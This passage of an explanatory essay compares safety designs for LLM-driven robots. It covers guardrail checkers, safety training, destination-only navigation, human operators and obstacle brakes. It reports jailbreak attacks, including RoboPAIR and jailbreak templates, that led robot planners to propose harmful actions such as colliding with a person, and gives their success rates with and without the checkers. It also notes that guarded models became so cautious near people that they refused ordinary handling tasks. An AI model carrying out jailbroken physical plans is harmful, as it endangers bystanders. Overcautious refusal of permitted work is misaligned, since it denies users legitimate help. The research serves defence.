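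## How does the separation compare with other ways to make a talking robot safe?

Separating speech from walking protects visitors from the language model but makes them depend on an operator, who can be distracted or press the wrong button. Other designs depend less on the operator. A checker can block unsafe movements that a language model proposes, developers can train the model to be careful, or conventional navigation software can do the walking. Alternatively, a person can do both the talking and the steering, without a language model.

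### A checker between the model and the motors

The trade-fair developer could keep her "walk" function but pass every plan through a program that can reject it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, called RoboGuard. The same five researchers had earlier written RoboPAIR, the program that got robots to carry out harmful requests.

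Before the robot starts work, its developer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's functions and some general safety rules. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. An ordinary program cannot enforce rules this vague, so a second language model turns them into specific constraints for the scene. It receives a map of the places and objects the robot knows about and works through the rules step by step. At the trade fair, the rule about hazardous areas might become "never go to the top of the stairs". The second model never receives the visitor's words, so nothing she says can make it drop a constraint.

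The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "never" or "not until". RoboGuard joins them into one formula,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

where each φ is a constraint and ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them. An ordinary program turns the formula into an automaton, a set of safe and unsafe states with rules for moving between them, and runs the plan through it one action at a time. If the plan is "go to the pillar, go to the top of the stairs, go to the coffee stand", the second action leads to an unsafe state. The program then rejects the plan and falls back on behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

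Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last stage never passes a plan that breaks the constraints. The proof does not show that the second language model wrote the right constraints, and the failures in their experiments came from errors in writing them. Getting them right sometimes required the model to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled Jackal robot whose plans came from GPT-4o. The harmful requests included requests to block an emergency exit and to collide with a person. Each attack had 210 trials in simulation.

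| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to RoboGuard's responses | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the map and the constraints | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, although there were only ten. On a physical Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, so the physical test does not show that RoboGuard works better outside simulation.

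The checker also depends on an accurate map. In one physical test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a constraint once it had found someone. If a child ran in front of the trade-fair robot, RoboGuard could protect her only once she appeared on the map.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a newer checker that examines camera images as well as the plan. It reviews the request, then each movement, and finally each time the robot opens its gripper or pours a liquid. Each check uses a small model that returns only a safety score, because a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds. The table shows how often robot arms caused harm or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

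| Model controlling the arm | Simulation, without → with the checker | Physical arm, without → with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 15.4% → 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 15.4% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9% → 38.5% |

The checker added only about four seconds to simulated tasks that took four minutes on average. But each result on the physical arm comes from 13 runs, and zero harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%. A checker also cannot make a clumsy model move precisely. Grok 4.7 hit the table and a camera, and part of the harm it caused came from unstable movement rather than bad decisions.

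The models became very cautious when people were near the physical arm. None of the four models that reached zero harm managed to hand a person a knife or move a cleaver around a hand. A robot at a trade fair is nearly always close to people, so it might hardly walk if a model this cautious controlled it.

Neither checker has been tested on a walking humanoid. A check made before the "walk" function's first step would not detect a visitor who enters the robot's path a second later.

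### Training the model to recognise danger

A checker would have less to catch if the model proposed fewer dangerous movements. Google DeepMind works on this in its Gemini Robotics models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, including policies against hateful speech, reasoning about safety before acting, and conventional low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

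The company measures progress with a series of tests called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based largely on injury reports from American hospitals. This version contains 319 written scenarios, 287 short computer-generated videos, and 164 images, each paired with a physical limit such as the heaviest object the robot can lift.

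The best models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios, but correctly judged the effect of a proposed action in at most 74%. When asked to point to objects that the robot could safely handle, models included a forbidden one in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury to within half a second.

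Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics model on 200 example images with written reasoning that listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and then gave an answer. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise answers that included a forbidden object. The resulting model broke the limits less often than any other in the comparison.

These models are now old. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it can control an entire humanoid, including its legs. A companion model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans tasks and calls the functions that carry them out. This is the opposite of separating speech from movement, because the same model holds the conversation and decides what the robot does.

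Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. They also tested how precisely it finds key events in videos, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers almost a metre in that time.

The newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether such a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada's announcement gives no scores. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reviews available tests, lists deciding whether to stop or continue as another skill that ASIMOV-Agentic covers. It lists other tests, which use simulations or videos, for reacting within a set time.

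Good scores would still not certify a robot. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour and does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. This criticism helps make the case for *ARC*'s own certification scheme, but the gap is real. ISO 13849 requires a safety function of grade *d* to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A test with a few hundred scenarios cannot demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near that low.

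In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Walking a 35-kilogram robot through a crowd would probably count as such work.

### Navigation software that accepts a destination

A language model can be useful without planning a route. *The Conversation is the Command* (Nwankwo and Rueckert, 2024) describes a system in which a person types a request such as "navigate to the secretary's office". The language model interprets the request, and another program looks up the office's coordinates. Conventional navigation software then plans a path and steers a four-legged Unitree Go1 around obstacles. If the program doesn't recognise a command, it sets the robot's speed to zero.

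Nwankwo told Communications of the ACM that letting a language model control the robot directly could make the robot's actions partly random, because language models sometimes generate false or inconsistent output. With navigation software between the model and the robot, a false output may send the robot to the wrong room, but the software still tries to avoid people on the way.

In tests with 21 people, mostly students, the system interpreted 99.13% of commands correctly, and the robot reached its destination in 97.96% of cases. It identified objects correctly only 55.2% of the time, so "go to the chair" was more likely to go wrong than "go to the office". The physical tests took place in an office and its corridors, which are much easier to navigate than a trade fair.

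Besides naming a place, the model in this system can trigger velocity commands through phrases such as "move forward." If these commands go straight to the walking software, they bypass the planner's obstacle avoidance. A stricter design would accept only names from a fixed list of destinations.

By contrast, in a more recent demonstration by Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack on request. The model chooses each step of the task and calls Spot's functions for navigation and arm movement, so more depends on its choices than in a system that only accepts a destination. Hansen and Xu give no success rate.

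On the trade-fair robot, a fixed list of destinations might contain the coffee stand, the exit and the information desk. Someone who took over the conversation could then send the robot to the wrong one, but could not make it run at a visitor.

### One person for the voice and the legs

Disney's Olaf and the robots in many Wizard of Oz studies don't use a language model. A person speaks through the robot's loudspeaker or triggers recorded lines, and that person or a colleague moves the robot.

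A single person who both speaks for the robot and steers it can keep its speech and movement consistent. She will not promise that the robot is staying where it is while she is moving it, and if a visitor shouts "stop", she can hear it and let go of the stick. However, inventing jokes for a crowd while steering may distract her at least as much as the phone calls distracted Strayer and Johnston's students.

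Recorded lines take less attention, but they cannot answer unexpected questions. A second person can provide the voice, but this doubles the labour and requires the two people to coordinate. With either method, the robot speaks only the languages its performers know, while a language model can switch between dozens.

### The five designs compared

No experiment seems to have compared all five designs, so the ratings below are engineering judgements. In the two designs where a model plans the movements, nobody steers the robot.

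| Design | Protection from model error | Protection from operator error | Labour per robot | Possible tasks | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model speaks and an operator steers | Complete for walking commands, none for advice | None | One attentive person | Open conversation, and walking where the operator chooses | Easy for the missing route |
| A checker reviews the model's movements | High in tests, but some unsafe plans pass | No operator, but the safety rules may be wrong | Occasional supervision | Anything the robot's functions allow | Hard, because the checker has to interpret the scene |
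| The model is trained for physical safety | Partial, and different for each model | No operator | Occasional supervision | Anything the robot's functions allow | Hardest, because every new model needs new tests |
| Navigation software walks to a named destination | Good against collisions, weaker against wrong destinations | No operator, but the map may be wrong | Occasional supervision, and mapping beforehand | Guiding and delivery between mapped places | Moderate, because the list is short and the planner is conventional |
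| A person speaks and steers | Complete, because there is no model | None, and the person is busier | One very busy person, or two | Whatever the performer can say and steer | Easy for the machine, hard for the performer |

Developers can combine these designs. A model trained for safety can propose a destination, navigation software can plan the route, and a checker can reject it.

### No route means no judgement about meaning

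The best argument for separation is that it doesn't depend on judging which sentences are dangerous. A checker has to classify a hammer as a possible weapon, or a cup of milk as dangerous above a power strip but harmless above a tray. The phone in the pouch has no connection to the legs, so they won't respond to a dangerous sentence even if nobody recognizes the danger.

This matters most when somebody keeps trying. If each attempt gets past a checker with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

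1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At RoboGuard's rate of 2.3%, 20 attempts give a 37% chance of at least one unsafe plan. At the best-informed attacker's rate of 5.2%, the chance is 66%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a checker that stops one wording will probably stop similar ones. A visitor is also unlikely to be running RoboPAIR. If the language model has no route to the walking controls, *p* is zero and the number of attempts doesn't matter.

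The argument for separation covers only harm that starts with the language model. Separation makes the robot safer overall only if the operator causes less harm than the software she replaces, and nobody has measured how often either causes harm in a crowd.

### Ten robots need ten operators

The main objection to separation is the labour it requires. Ten robots that each work eight hours a day need 80 hours of attentive steering a day, plus cover for breaks.

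Robots that walk by themselves can share supervisors. In a made-up example, each of ten robots needs a person's help 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need help at once about 9% of the time, so one supervisor could manage all ten if the waiting robots can stand still safely. This is why a company with a large fleet would want to give up the hand controllers.

Separation also prevents the robot from doing useful things on its own when somebody asks. If a blind visitor wants to find the exit, the language model can only describe the way, and its description may be wrong. A robot with navigation software could walk there beside her. An operator who overhears the request can also steer the robot to the exit, but somebody who lives alone and asks a home robot for a glass of water has no operator in the room.

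These objections are weak for a robot that a company rents as an entertainer for an afternoon, because the owner has to send somebody with it anyway and the audience mostly wants to talk to it. The objections are much stronger for a robot that guides hospital visitors all day, where navigation software with a fixed list of destinations is probably the better choice.

### Brakes that cannot steer

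An owner can keep the human operator and add obstacle detection to protect visitors from some of the operator's mistakes. The language model then only speaks, the operator steers, and obstacle detection can only slow or stop the robot. The following is an engineering analysis of this design, not a description of an existing robot.

The obstacle detector sends the walking software a number *s* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the operator's command:

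v = s × v_operator

The software multiplies the operator's forward, sideways and turning speeds by the same number from the detector, which keeps the robot on the path the operator chose. If the operator asks for no movement, the result is zero whatever the detector sends, so a faulty detector cannot start the robot walking. The software should treat any value above 1 as 1 and a missing signal as 0. The conversation does not appear in the formula, so noninterference still holds for the software.

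The detector can work out the highest safe speed from the free space ahead. If *d* is that space minus a safety margin, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration, the limit is

v_max = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a margin of half a metre, an assumed delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot may walk at about 1.5 metres per second with 2 metres free, and at about 0.8 metres per second with 1 metre free. With half a metre free, it must stand still. These limits assume a stationary obstacle, so the margin should be larger where people walk towards the robot. The detector should also consider only the direction of travel, because otherwise the robot could not back away from a wall.

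This would help with several of the remaining faults. At 1 metre per second, the robot would stop in 0.7 metres, instead of the 1.25 metres it needs when the operator has to react. It would also stop for a child hidden from the operator by the robot's body, and for a child behind the robot when the operator confuses its left and right or its forwards and backwards. If the hand controller lost its signal, the robot could brake for a person before the link-loss timeout ended.

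The robot can still give bad advice, hit someone with its arm or fall over. An object detector may miss a flight of stairs leading down, unless it also treats missing floor as an obstacle. Stopping a kick halfway could topple the robot, but the software could block a stored kick or dance from starting while anybody is within reach. That might have prevented the injuries in Xiangyang and Urumqi, if the sensors had covered the area the leg swung through.

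The detector also introduces false stops. If it checks the path ten times a second and one check in 10,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, the robot will stop needlessly 3.6 times an hour. Requiring two reports in a row would nearly eliminate false stops from random errors and delay real stops by only a tenth of a second, or 10 centimetres of travel at 1 metre per second. It would not help with a reflection or a flapping banner, which can trigger many checks in a row.

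A false stop is a small nuisance at a trade fair, but it can be dangerous on a road. Suppose Edward's operator is walking a robot with this system across a street 7 metres wide, and the detector stops it halfway because of a plastic bag. She needs a button that overrides the detector while she holds it down. If the software limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second during an override, the remaining 3.5 metres take about 12 seconds, which is a long time to be in the path of traffic. A higher limit would let the robot clear the road faster, but it would also allow a harder collision if the obstacle turned out to be a person.

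The override also lets the operator switch off her own protection. If false stops are frequent, she may hold the button down continuously. The software can end each override after a few seconds and record it, so that the owner notices when the detector needs adjusting.

Visitors can misuse the brakes as well. Children will soon discover they can trap the robot by standing in front of it, and the operator must then either ask them to move or turn the robot away. She may also start to rely on the detector and watch the crowd less closely. An owner could check for this in rehearsal by turning the detector off and having a colleague step in front of the slowly walking robot, to see whether the operator still lets go of the stick in time.
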